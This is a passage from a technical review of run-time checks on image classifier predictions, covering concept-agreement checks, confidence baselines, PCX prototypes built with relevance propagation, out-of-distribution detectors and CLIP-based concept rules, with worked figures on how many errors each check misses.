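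A CIFAR-10 picture passes the check only if the detectors find exactly nine concepts in it. In some flagged pictures they found fewer than six. After adjusting for group sizes, these made up 75% of the flagged pictures for which at most half the workers agreed on a class. A low count can therefore indicate that a picture is unclear to anyone. But only 0.7% of the test pictures had counts this low, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that a low count explains only one kind of error.

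The check missed some pictures that were about as hard for people as the ones it flagged. In the survey, workers were right 84% of the time on pictures that the network got wrong and the check passed, about as often as on flagged pictures.

### The errors that pass

An accuracy of 93% among passed predictions doesn't measure how many of the classifier's errors the check catches. For CIFAR-10, this can be calculated from the survey's tables. The classifier was wrong on 11.7% of all test pictures, by the survey's estimate. On 6.6% of all test pictures, the classifier was wrong and the check passed its answer. So about 56% of the wrong answers (6.6 ÷ 11.7) passed the check.

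The estimate of 11.7% comes partly from a sample of the pictures. The network's measured accuracy was 88.8%, so 11.2% of its answers were wrong. Using that figure, 59% of the wrong answers would have passed the check. With either figure, the check missed more than half of the errors.

For the other two datasets, the corresponding figures can be calculated from coverage and accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, 70% of predictions passed and 1% of those were wrong, so 0.7% of all predictions were wrong and passed. The other 30% were flagged and 23% of those were wrong, so 6.9% of all predictions were wrong and flagged. On CIFAR-100, 29.4% of all predictions were wrong and passed (84% × 35%), and 11.2% were wrong and flagged (16% × 70%).

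| Dataset | Wrong and passed | Wrong and flagged | Right but flagged | Missed-error rate (wrong answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.6% | 5.1% | 3.7% | 56% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.7% | 6.9% | 23.1% | 9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.4% | 11.2% | 4.8% | 72% |

The Fashion-MNIST rate is rough because the published accuracy of 99% is rounded. The true rate could be from about 5% to 14%.

A check that flagged predictions at random would miss errors at the same rate as it passes correct predictions, which would be 91% on CIFAR-10, 70% on Fashion-MNIST and 84% on CIFAR-100. The concept check missed far fewer errors than this on Fashion-MNIST but only modestly fewer on CIFAR-100, where it still missed 72%. On Fashion-MNIST, however, it flagged more than three correct predictions for every wrong one.

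The threshold may be part of the problem on CIFAR-100. For each class, 99 of the 4,950 concepts should be present and the other 4,851 absent. If the detectors find no concepts, their output still matches every class on 4,851 concepts, which is exactly 0.98 of the total, so any prediction passes under the stated rule.

With K classes, each class should have a share 2/K of the concepts present, so a result with no detected concepts has an agreement of 1 − 2/K. For ten classes this is 0.8, far below the threshold of 1 used on CIFAR-10, so the check would flag the prediction. On CIFAR-100, the check would flag a prediction if the detectors found all 99 concepts of some other class, which gives an agreement of 0.96. It would not flag one if they found no concepts, which gives 0.98, although the survey had linked a low number of detected concepts to unclear pictures.

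### Agreement between two readings of the same labels

A stricter threshold would catch more of the errors on CIFAR-100, but on the other two datasets the threshold is already 1, the maximum. More fundamentally, the check may not test the reasons for a prediction at all. The class label completely determines the expected concepts, so the concept labels for cat and dog add no information to the class labels "cat" and "dog". The network's original output layer and the new one learn from the same labels and use the same activations, so when they agree, the owner learns that two readings of those activations point to the same class.

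Suppose a classifier is trained on wolves, huskies and zebras, with snow in every wolf photograph and in no others. The wolf/zebra detector has to respond to wolves and zebras but not to huskies, and snow is as useful for this as it is for predicting the class. If the classifier then labels a photograph of a husky in snow "wolf", the detectors can easily return 1 for wolf/husky because the animal is not a zebra, 1 for wolf/zebra because there is snow, and 0 for husky/zebra. These values match the row for "wolf" exactly, so the wrong prediction passes with full agreement.

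Nanda and colleagues measured accuracy, resistance to attack and the link with human difficulty. They didn't plant a shortcut to test whether the check flags predictions that depend on it. Their design allows the concept layer to be attached to an earlier part of the network, which might make the two readings more independent. But the detectors would still learn from labels that reward them for using snow.

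With only three classes, the concepts barely differ from the classes. As far as the training labels go, something that cats and dogs have and zebras lack is just "not a zebra". Dietterich and Bakiri made the same observation about an older technique from the 1990s in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*. They give each class a codeword, a string of zeros and ones, and train a separate yes-or-no function for each position. To classify a new input, software evaluates all the functions and picks the class whose codeword differs from their outputs in the fewest positions. For three classes, only three positions remain after removing duplicates and useless ones, and each singles out one class.

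Each row in the table of pair concepts is a codeword in an error-correcting code. With ten classes, the rows for any two classes differ in 16 of the 45 positions, so an error-correcting system could tolerate up to seven mistakes and still find the right class. The concept check with a threshold of 1 instead uses these mismatches to flag the prediction. Nanda and colleagues recognise the similarity, but point out that error-correcting codes lack an explanation check and a built-in option to reject.

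However, it is easy to let a classifier decline to answer. *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023) describes rejection as a natural use of error correction, in which the classifier declines to answer if its output is too far from the codeword of every class. The remaining difference is that the concept check is said to provide explanations.

Twenty-five years before machine-checkable concepts, Dietterich and Bakiri also compared arbitrary codes with codes whose positions have a meaning. Their comparison shows a tension between readability and reliable automatic checking. For handwritten digits, a meaningful six-position code might record features such as a vertical line or a closed curve. People can read such a code, but it is poor at correcting errors. In their example, 4 and 5 differ only in whether they have a curve open to the left, so a mistake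 in that position turns one into the other. A 15-position code with no readable meaning can correct any three mistakes.

They add that codes help only if mistakes in different positions are fairly independent. If the functions fail together, they can produce a consistent string for the wrong class. This matters for the concept check too, because the detectors for wolf/husky and wolf/zebra use the same activations, and anything that makes the network misclassify a husky as a wolf is likely to affect both.

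Even properly named concepts can carry information about the class instead of their own content. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this task leakage and defines it as a detector's output containing more information about the class than the true concept does. The paper also reviews earlier findings that a detector can be accurate without relying only on features of its concept.

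*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels between images before training. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, so a model that depended on the named concepts should do no better than chance. Most of the models tested were at or near chance, but one, LF-CBM, remained almost as accurate as with the true labels because its last layer predicted the class from the exact values of the concept activations. Pair concepts are a more extreme case, since their labels contain only class information.

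Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up concepts people can recognise in order to automate every step, and that their concepts may not meet other goals of explanation. They compare the approach to machine-checkable proofs in mathematics, where it matters more that a computer can verify each step than that a person can easily read it.

The comparison with a proof checker is helpful but limited. A proof checker applies rules of logic that mathematicians have already accepted, so its approval is evidence that a proof is valid even if nobody reads it. The concept check's only rule is that a "cat" prediction should come with the outputs typical of cats, and nobody has judged whether whatever produces those outputs is a good reason to predict "cat".

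### Comparison with plain confidence

If the check mainly measures how firmly the network's activations point to one class, a simpler measure of the same thing, such as the network's confidence, should work about as well. A function called softmax turns class scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 4.1 for "wolf" and 2.7 for "husky" become 80% and 20%. The network's confidence is the highest probability, here 80%, and software can flag every prediction whose confidence is too low.

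Raw confidence is often too high. In a ten-class test reported in *ShiftGuard* (2026), a network was 98.1% confident on average but only 92.4% accurate. Nanda and colleagues corrected for this with temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by the same number before the softmax step. Dividing by 2 would lower the confidence in "wolf" from 80% to 67%. Developers use held-out data to choose the number so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

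The researchers set a confidence threshold that passed the same share of predictions as the concept check. The predictions that passed each check had very similar accuracy, even when the researchers varied the thresholds. This means about the same number of errors passed both checks, so the confidence check also missed roughly 56% of the wrong answers on CIFAR-10. The concept check's one clear advantage was that an attacker had to alter a picture much more to get past it.

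Even if confidence and concept agreement miss the same number of errors, they may miss them on different pictures, and an owner could then catch more errors by using both. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that using both would help much. It studies scores that measure how far an image's activations lie from those of training images.

Used alone, distance from the predicted class detected errors better than distance from the whole training set, by 5.6 points of AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Combining each distance with the model's confidence shrank the difference to about 0.2 points. Training has already put the information that separates the classes into the part of the activations that the output layer uses, so confidence reflects that information too.

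Shin and Kim looked for information that confidence misses by removing the 512 directions in which the activations vary most and measuring how unusual the remainder was for the predicted class. Adding this measure to confidence matched or improved error detection in 382 of 385 tests on altered or unusual images, and it helped most when confidence alone detected errors poorly. Pair concepts aren't designed to find this kind of information, because their detectors learn only to separate classes. Other distances can make error detection worse, as one did when added to confidence in *ShiftGuard*.

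Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, found the same pattern with a different check. They changed each picture slightly in six ways, for example by rotating or blurring it, and recorded whether the prediction stayed the same. Across 201 evaluations, this score was on average worse than plain confidence at finding errors in unaltered pictures for every model family. For one family, it needed 8 to 15 times as much computation.

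The fragility check provably overlaps with the model's confidence. In the wolf example, the wolf score is 1.4 higher than the husky score, so a small change to the picture can flip the label only if the drop in the wolf score and the rise in the husky score add up to at least 1.4. A prediction is fragile mostly because this gap is small, and a small gap already shows up as low confidence. The check added information only where confidence was misleading, as with some kinds of noise and with deliberate attacks. Similarly, machine-checkable concepts did no better than confidence on ordinary pictures but held up better against attackers.

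### Codes without explanations, and concepts with names

Later researchers have developed the two sides of the idea separately. In *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations*, Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026) keep the codewords but do not claim to explain anything. Their networks find objects in pictures or label every pixel of a street scene. Each network predicts the value at each position of a codeword instead of producing one output per class, and any two codewords differ in exactly half of their positions.

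Software then looks for the set of class probabilities that best fits the predicted string. If the positions contradict one another, no set fits perfectly, and the size of the misfit measures how inconsistent the output is. This method detected disturbed pictures as well as or better than earlier methods, and needed only one run of the network. But the misfit was also larger on undisturbed pictures when the network was unsure of the class, so a detector that ignores confidence will raise false alarms on pictures that are merely difficult. Görnhardt and colleagues therefore had to estimate how much misfit to expect at each level of confidence and look for departures from that.

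In *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025) used named concepts instead. They asked GPT-3.5, a language model, for distinctive visual features of each class, such as "humps on back" for a camel. CLIP, the vision-language model, then measures how well a picture matches each feature. With ten features for each of ten classes, software ranks all 100 by how well they match and selects the top ten. It predicts the class with the most features in the top ten, and the score is that class's share of them. If seven of the ten belong to "camel", the score is 0.7. A refined version, ORCA-R, gives higher-ranked features more weight.

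Nguyen and colleagues report how many wrong answers pass when the threshold lets 95% of the right ones through. These are their figures for one version of CLIP:

| Dataset | Wrong answers that pass, plain confidence | Wrong answers that pass, ORCA-R |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.7% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.1% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | 72.9% | 71.7% |
| EuroSAT (satellite pictures) | 80.2% | 71.3% |
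| RESISC45 (aerial and satellite scenes) | 80.4% | 76.5% |

The named concepts did better on every dataset, but more than half of the errors still passed. With another version of CLIP, the improvement on CIFAR-10 was only 0.3 percentage points, from 63.0% to 62.7%. The AUROC on CIFAR-10 was also nearly the same, at 0.889 for confidence and 0.890 for ORCA-R.

The check with unnamed pair concepts also lets through about 95% of the right answers on CIFAR-10, and it lets through 56% to 59% of the wrong ones. It used a different network with nearly the same accuracy, so the comparison is loose, but naming the concepts does not seem to have made error detection worse.

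The names clearly help explain why a prediction was flagged. In one example, CLIP mistook a ship for an automobile because there was a road in the picture, and plain confidence was high. The score was low because the best-matching features were split between two classes, with "four wheels" belonging to automobiles and "cargo area" to trucks. A person reading the list could see that the model had taken the ship for a road vehicle.

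The mistake was still flagged only because the ten features were split between classes. If all ten had belonged to "automobile", the same mistake, made for the same reason, would have passed with a perfect score. The method chooses its prediction by counting features, so the score mostly measures how clearly one class won. In that respect it resembles confidence and the agreement score for pair concepts.

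Using named concepts also reintroduced some human work. For CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT, Nguyen and colleagues picked the ten most distinctive features of each class by hand. For datasets with more classes, they started from an existing collection with up to 500 candidates per class, and software kept the ones that best matched that class's images. This removes the manual step, but it selects features because they appear with the class, and snow appears with wolves in the biased training set. If "snowy ground" were among the candidates for "wolf", the software could well keep it, and snow would then count as evidence for the prediction. The owner could read the list and delete "snowy ground", which is impossible with a concept called wolf/zebra.

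*Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) uses two networks. The first selects a few concepts from the picture, and the second must classify the picture from those concepts alone, or abstain if they are not convincing. A prediction therefore can't depend on a part of the picture that the selected concepts leave out. The method builds on an earlier framework that proves bounds on how relevant the selected features are to the answer. That framework was hard to apply to raw pixels, and using concepts instead makes it practical for larger images. But the paper offers no causal guarantee, and an owner who wants to check an existing classifier would have to replace it with this pair of networks.

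## How can a prediction be compared with the model's usual use of concepts?

An explanation-conformity check needs a standard to compare a prediction with. The standard can come from the class labels, as with machine-checkable concepts, from a person who writes a rule, or from the model's own past predictions. With past predictions, software can work out which concepts usually contribute to a "flamingo" prediction and flag any flamingo prediction with a different mix. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a method called Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX) in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*.

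In the main example, feathers, red colour and water all contribute when a network labels a photograph "flamingo". Judging whether this prediction is normal requires comparing these contributions with those in typical flamingo predictions. Here, water contributes more than usual and red contributes less, which suggests a pale bird with a lot of water behind it.

PCX analyzes a trained network without changing it. It treats each channel of one inner layer as a concept. A channel is a set of activations that respond to the same pattern at different places in the picture. A person names a channel, for example "feather", by looking at the training pictures in which it contributed most. Some channels may not match anything people have a word for.

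### Relevance scores for concepts

To find out how much each channel contributed, PCX uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the class score and distributes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Each neuron receives a share in proportion to its input to the layer above:

R(i) = sum over all j of [z(i, j) ÷ z(j)] × R(j)

R(j) is the relevance score of neuron j in the upper layer. The contribution z(i, j) is the activation of neuron i multiplied by the weight of its connection to j, and z(j) is the sum of all contributions to j.

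Suppose the flamingo score is 5, of which the feather channel contributed 3 and the red channel 2, and these are their relevance scores. In the layer below, a texture detector contributed 4 to the feather channel and an edge detector contributed 2, so they get two thirds and one third of the feather channel's 3, which is 2 and 1. The total stays the same from layer to layer. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a conservative decomposition. The version of LRP in PCX also adds a tiny number to z(j), because dividing by a total close to zero would produce enormous scores.

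PCX adds up each channel's relevance over the whole image and divides the total by the sum of the absolute values for all channels. In the example, feather gets 0.6 and red gets 0.4. One backward pass through the network gives these numbers for every layer.

The division discards the size of the class score, so PCX would give the same result if the flamingo score were 50 instead of 5 but the shares were the same. Confidence, by contrast, depends only on the class scores.

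### The log-likelihood of a prediction

The training pictures of each class serve as the reference set. PCX computes the relevance scores for all of them, which turns each picture into a point in a space with one dimension per concept. It then describes the cloud of points for each class with a mixture of Gaussians, or bell-shaped distributions:

p(ν) = λ₁ N(ν; μ₁, Σ₁) + λ₂ N(ν; μ₂, Σ₂) + …

Here ν is the list of relevance scores for one prediction. Each Gaussian has a centre μ, which Dreyer and colleagues call a prototype, and a weight λ, which is its share of the class. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each concept varies and which concepts vary together. A new prediction's score is log p(ν), its log-likelihood under the mixture for the predicted class. Software can flag every prediction that scores below a chosen threshold.

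Take a class with one prototype and two concepts. The typical flamingo prediction has feather at 0.6 and red at 0.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated. The log-likelihood is then highest at the prototype and falls by half the sum of the squared deviations, measured in standard deviations:

fall = ½ × [((feather − 0.6) ÷ 0.1)² + ((red − 0.4) ÷ 0.1)²]

For a new prediction at (0.6, 0.1), feather has its usual value and red is three standard deviations too low. The log-likelihood falls by ½ × (0 + 9) = 4.5, and the probability density is therefore about a ninetieth of its peak. Subtracting the prototype from the prediction gives (0, −0.3), so the software can report that the model used red much less than usual. The missing 0.3 went to concepts outside the example, such as water.

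Correlations can change the result considerably. Suppose feather tends to go up when red goes down, with a correlation of −0.8. The same prediction now falls 12.5 below the peak, because red dropped and feather didn't rise to match. A prediction at (0.9, 0.1) follows the usual pattern, so it falls only 5 below the peak, compared with 9 without the correlation.

A class can have several prototypes because a network may recognise the same thing in several ways. With eight prototypes, Dreyer and colleagues found separate ones for brown, white and black hens, and for polar bears on ice and in water. For fireboats, a single prototype showed a boat spraying water, and using more prototypes separated spraying boats from the rest.

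### Relevance scores or raw activations

It would be simpler to skip LRP and compare the activations themselves. Dreyer and colleagues tested both on families of similar animals in ImageNet, such as cats or snakes. They fitted the Gaussians to eight species from one family, then measured how well the log-likelihood separated new pictures of those species from pictures of five others in the same family. These are the AUC scores, where 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect:

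| Numbers compared | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP relevance | 70.9 | 78.8 | 82.8 |
| Activation × gradient | 70.4 | 78.3 | 72.9 |
| Average activation | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.2 |
| Highest activation | 54.3 | 57.7 | 57.3 |

Raw activations were only slightly better than guessing on all three networks. Relevance scores do better because they filter out whatever the network encodes but doesn't use for the predicted class. On two of the networks, computing relevance by multiplying each activation by its gradient worked almost as well as using LRP.

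Relevance scores had a smaller advantage in a test of whether they identify the channels that affect the class score most. The researchers set channels to zero, starting with the most important ones according to the nearest prototype, and measured how far the class score dropped. On VGG-16, the result was 12.2 for LRP and 11.9 for the better of the two activation measures; on ResNet-18, the results were 14.2 and 13.1. A high relevance score is therefore some evidence that a channel affects the class score, but not that it decides the label.

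### Detecting foreign images

Most of the numerical evidence for PCX comes from a related task, detecting images that don't belong to any of the model's classes. Dreyer and colleagues trained networks on CUB-200, a dataset of images of 200 bird species, and tested them on pictures of rooms, landscapes, textures and objects. They did the same with networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using different sets of out-of-class images.

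PCX was compared with three established methods: softmax confidence, the energy score and the Mahalanobis method. Softmax confidence and the energy score both use only the class scores. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of e to the power of each class score. With scores of 4.1 for "wolf" and 2.7 for "husky", the confidence in "wolf" is 80% and the energy score is 4.3. If both class scores were 3 points lower, the confidence would still be 80% but the energy score would drop to 1.3, so a low energy score can show that no class fits well. The Mahalanobis method measures how far the activations lie from the average for a class, taking their usual variation into account.

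| Method | CUB-200 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 92.0 | 85.5 | 95.9 |
| Energy score | 87.4 | 89.5 | 99.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.8 | 64.7 | 84.3 |
| PCX, plain distance to prototype | 97.1 | 80.9 | 98.8 |
| PCX, log-likelihood | 98.0 | 87.2 | 99.1 |

These AUC scores are averages over three networks and four sets of foreign images. PCX was clearly best on the birds, but the energy score was slightly better on the other two datasets and takes far less computation. The energy score's poor average on the birds comes mainly from EfficientNet, where it scored about 71. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18 it scored about 96, compared with 98 to 99 for PCX.

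The plain distance does not account for how concepts vary, but using it lowered the score by only 0.9 points on the CUB-200 bird dataset. CUB-200 has about 30 training photographs per species, too few to estimate how hundreds of channels vary together, and Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that PCX becomes unstable with little data. On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures per class, using the covariance raised the score by 6.3 points.

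Relevance patterns didn't consistently outperform simpler scores in later tests either. In *NERO*, Chhetri, Korhonen and colleagues (2025) measured how far a prediction's relevance scores lie from the average for each class, and added two further signals. They trained networks on endoscopy pictures of three healthy parts of the gut and used five other classes, including diseases, as foreign images. With the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar pictures, 19% of foreign ones passed on one network and 29% on another, the lowest figures among 11 methods. But in *When Confidence Lacks Concepts* (Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), NERO had an AUC score of 77 on retinal scans and 74 on tissue slides, compared with 84 and 93 for the energy score.

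Their newer method, CAPS, pushes the activations in a direction typical of the predicted class and measures how much the class score changes. A familiar picture already has the typical features, so the push should change the score little. CAPS scored 94 on the retinal scans and 95 on the tissue slides, the best of 13 methods on both. On endoscopy pictures, it scored 80, below the Mahalanobis method's 84. The network had confidently labelled some foreign pictures even though the class's usual concepts were barely active. A clinician looked at these pictures and found that the expected clinical features were missing.

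In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active features. Their method, SAID, compares these features with the average for the predicted class at several layers, without using relevance scores. With ImageNet as the familiar data, SAID's average AUC on a vision transformer was 92.4, compared with 70.8 for the energy score. On ResNet-50 the two were much closer, at 89.6 and 87.1. Training an autoencoder for every layer takes considerable computing power.

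SAID detects foreign images well even though it compares what the network encodes, not what contributed to the prediction. Success on foreign images is therefore weaker evidence for an explanation check. These tests also contain few of the cases that matter most for an explanation check, such as a wolf in snow shown to a classifier trained on wolves in snow, because those images resemble the training images.

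### Explaining a detector that is already in use

An owner who prefers the energy score can still get an explanation in terms of concepts. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues developed a method that explains why an existing detector accepted or rejected a picture (*Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, 2023). They tested it on five detectors, including the three in the table above, using a classifier that identified 50 kinds of animals with 92% accuracy.

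Their software learns up to 100 directions in the activations, each standing for a concept, and a small network that rebuilds the activations from the concept scores alone. The rest of the classifier and the detector then run on the rebuilt activations. If the detector still separates familiar from foreign images as well as before, the concepts contain what it needs. Choi and colleagues call this detection completeness:

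completeness = (AUC with rebuilt activations − 0.5) ÷ (AUC with original activations − 0.5)

If a detector had an AUC of 0.90, a completeness of 0.75 would mean that the version using only concepts reached 0.80.

An earlier method learned concepts for the classifier alone. These concepts preserved nearly all of the classifier's accuracy, with a classification completeness of 0.977, but their detection completeness was only 0.774 for the detector that uses softmax confidence. Choi and colleagues added three requirements to the training: the rebuilt activations should match the originals, the detector's score for each picture should stay the same, and the concept scores should differ clearly between accepted and rejected pictures. Detection completeness then rose to 0.960 for softmax confidence and from 0.671 to 0.943 for the energy score. The training needs a collection of foreign images,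 which may be hard to get in some fields.

To explain a decision, the software compares the picture's concept scores with the average for familiar pictures of the predicted class. It ranks the concepts by their Shapley values, which measure how much each one adds to detection completeness. For pictures labelled "collie", the top two were "furry dog skin" and "oval dog face", names that people chose after looking at examples. The energy detector accepted one unfamiliar picture because it contained fur and scored as high on that concept as a normal collie. The classifier also labelled a horse "collie", but the detector rejected the picture because its concept scores didn't resemble a collie's. This rejection counts as a detection error because the horse was a familiar animal, even though it stopped a wrong answer.

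For "dolphin", one of the two most important concepts was the wavy surface of the sea. The sea may be a fair clue that a picture is familiar, but it's a poor reason to call something a dolphin. The scores don't measure which of these matters to the owner. Choi and colleagues didn't test whether their explanations help people judge a detector, and they consider such a study harder to design than one for an ordinary classifier.

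### Unusual predictions can be right

PCX can catch mistakes that a person would recognise at once from the list of concepts. Heydari and colleagues applied it to a network that finds cars in drone pictures of floods. The network misidentified a roof window as a white car, and PCX flagged the prediction because the concept "white vehicle side windows" had contributed far more than usual. This is one example from a pilot study, so it doesn't show how often PCX catches such errors.

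Correct predictions can be just as unusual. Dreyer and colleagues show four that had low log-likelihoods: an ostrich behind a fence, a cat asleep on a blanket with a jaguar pattern, an eagle hanging in a room as an exhibit, and a very blurry ambulance. Flagging the ostrich prediction was a false alarm if the check is meant to find wrong answers, but an owner who cares about the reasons for a prediction might want to know that the fence contributed strongly to this one.

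With eight prototypes for the same network's "white wolf" class, one had a high relevance score for fences, because enough of the training pictures show wolves behind them. A fence therefore makes an ostrich prediction unusual but is a normal part of a wolf prediction, although it is no better a reason for predicting a wolf.

### Usual predictions can have bad reasons

The clearest example is the "carton" class in ImageNet. Dreyer and colleagues examined its prototype in VGG-16 and found that the most characteristic concept was a grey watermark in Chinese characters that covers the whole picture. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) had described the same shortcut in the same network. Many carton pictures also have a web address or date in the bottom right corner, but the network is unlikely to use those because standard image preparation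 crops them out.

A new carton picture with the watermark matches the prototype, so PCX passes it. A carton picture without the watermark lacks the most typical concept, so PCX could flag it even if the network had recognised the box itself, which is a better reason for the prediction than the watermark.

The watermark also affects classes where one would not expect it. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, added seven random Chinese characters to each of 998 ordinary pictures and tested 20 ImageNet networks. Classes such as "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" responded to the characters. In GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to them, so correcting only the carton class would leave most of the affected classes uncorrected.

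Dreyer and colleagues found a second shortcut among the carton pictures. Some show cats sitting in boxes, and the network used cat features as evidence for "carton". With a single prototype, these predictions had low log-likelihoods, so PCX could flag them. Confidence alone could not flag them because the network's confidence was very high. With more prototypes, the cat pictures got their own prototype and became typical. Adding prototypes generally improved outlier detection, but here it would have made PCX miss this shortcut.

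A picture can pass this comparison even if it doesn't show the predicted class. VGG-16 labelled a blurry picture from another dataset "Windsor tie", and under PCX it closely matched a prototype for that class. Blur was the top concept for both, because many of the training pictures of Windsor ties have a low resolution and the network had learned to treat blur as a sign of a tie. The concepts at least made the failure easy to understand, which an energy score alone would not have done.

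### How much work is left for people

PCX measures whether a prediction is usual, but a person has to decide whether the usual reasons are sound. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a person review the prototypes once, so that software can then assign each new prediction to a prototype or flag it as an outlier. The reviewer can also mark a prototype as suspect. For example, one prototype for "buckeye" shows whole trees without the fruit, and Dreyer and colleagues propose attaching a warning to predictions that resemble it. In the flood pictures, one of the four car prototypes consists of blurry vehicles and covers 11% of the training examples, and Heydari and colleagues recommend a similar warning for it.

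Nobody has timed this work for PCX, so this is a rough estimate. A model with 1,000 classes and eight prototypes per class has 8,000 prototypes. Judging a prototype takes much longer than judging a single prediction, because the reviewer has to look at several concepts and at example pictures for each. At ten minutes per prototype, the review would take about 1,300 hours. That is slightly less than the 1,500 hours needed to check one day's output of 250,000 wildlife pictures by hand, and the owner has to review the prototypes only once per model.

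If the threshold flags 5% of the pictures, people will need to review 12,500 predictions a day. At 22 seconds each, this would take about 76 hours, or a working day for ten people instead of nearly 190. A stricter threshold or warnings on common prototypes would increase the workload. For example, if the owner marked the watermark prototype as suspect, most carton predictions could need review. Retraining the network would also mean reviewing the prototypes again, since its channels may no longer respond to the same things.

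## How can written rules about named concepts be checked at run time?

A written rule can forbid a reason however common it is, whereas a comparison with past predictions accepts any reason the model has used often enough, including the watermark on carton pictures. Someone who knows the subject writes the rule once, and software applies it to every prediction. This requires a precise language for the rules and a way to measure named concepts inside a classifier that was not trained on their names.

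Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, provided both. Their rule language, Con_spec, has two kinds of basic statement. One is true if the classifier predicts a certain class, and the other is true if one concept is stronger than another in a given picture. Authors can combine these statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if". A rule for trucks might be:

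predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

If the classifier predicts "truck" and "wheels" is not stronger than "ears", the check flags the prediction. The rule has no effect on predictions of other classes. Because the rule compares two concepts, whoever writes it doesn't have to decide how strong "wheels" must be to count as present.

### Mapping a classifier into CLIP's space

CLIP can measure how well a picture matches a phrase. To get a vector for "metallic", Mangal and colleagues put the word into dozens of captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", and average the vectors that CLIP's text encoder produces. Unlike TCAV, this method doesn't require collecting example pictures.

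The classifier under examination has its own activations, which are not comparable with CLIP's vectors. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, found that a linear map can connect the two surprisingly well. They run the same pictures through both models. Write h(x) for the classifier's activations on picture x and g(x) for CLIP's vector. The software then chooses a matrix M and a vector d that minimise the average of

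‖M h(x) + d − g(x)‖²

An analyst fits the map once and can then look for any concept that CLIP can represent. SemanticLens, a later tool, also uses a vision-language model to name what a network has learned.

Moayeri and colleagues tested the map on RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with labels for 18 attributes such as wheels, ears and wings. When they compared a random picture with an attribute to a random picture without it, the picture with the attribute had the higher similarity score about 80% of the time. The map works less well when the classifier has fewer activations than CLIP's vectors have dimensions.

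The strength of a concept is the cosine similarity between the mapped activations and the concept's vector. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "truck" and the similarities are 0.27 for wheels, 0.24 for metallic, 0.25 for tail and 0.19 for ears. The prediction passes the rule "wheels > ears" but fails "metallic > tail" by 0.01, even if the photograph shows an ordinary truck. This also happens with real photographs of trucks, because the mapped activations do not separate "metallic" from "tail" well.

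These similarities measure what the activations encode, not how much each concept contributed to the label, so the language cannot express the earlier rule that snow may contribute at most a tenth of a wolf score. The closest rule is "muzzle > snow" for wolves, which could flag a wolf in a snowfield even if the classifier recognised it by its muzzle.

### Proving a rule in advance

Mangal and colleagues first tried to prove rules before deployment. Testing a rule on 1,000 trucks shows only that it holds for those trucks, but a proof covers every input in some region. Their classifier, a fairly small image network called ResNet18, was 96.73% accurate on RIVAL10.

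To prove "wheels > ears" for trucks, a solver searches the region for a counterexample, meaning a set of activations where "truck" gets the highest class score but ears are at least as strong as wheels. If none exists, the rule holds throughout the region. The solver can ignore the layers that process the picture because the class scores and concept similarities are both computed from the same 512 activations. Mangal and colleagues proved that checking the rule on these activations is equivalent to checking it on the pictures.

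This makes the problem much easier. The network's last layer is linear, and so is the map to CLIP. Cosine similarity divides by the length of the mapped vector z, but this length is the same on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. With w and e for the wheels and ears vectors, scaled to length one, a counterexample must satisfy

z · e ≥ z · w

This is a linear inequality, and the solver needed no more than a few seconds per rule.

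The hard part is choosing the region, because nobody knows how to describe mathematically which activations real photographs can produce. Mangal and colleagues used a box that runs from the lowest to the highest value of each activation among pictures labelled "truck". A box with 512 dimensions has about 10¹⁵⁴ corners, and most of the activation combinations inside it probably match no photograph. A rule can therefore fail in the box even if it holds for every real photograph of a truck.

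Violations became smaller when the researchers used only correctly classified pictures, and smaller still when they split the trucks into 11 boxes and the cars into ten, based on patterns in the activations. All the rules held in only three of these boxes, each containing a single picture. A proof about a single picture only confirms a comparison that software could make directly. When the researchers used CLIP itself as the classifier, the solver found a counterexample to every rule they tried, even in boxes that extended only a quarter of a standard deviation from the average.

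Mangal and colleagues often traced rule violations to unrealistic activations in the box, though some violations may indicate real faults in the model. They suggest checking rules at run time, when every set of activations comes from an actual picture.

### Patterns of 324 comparisons

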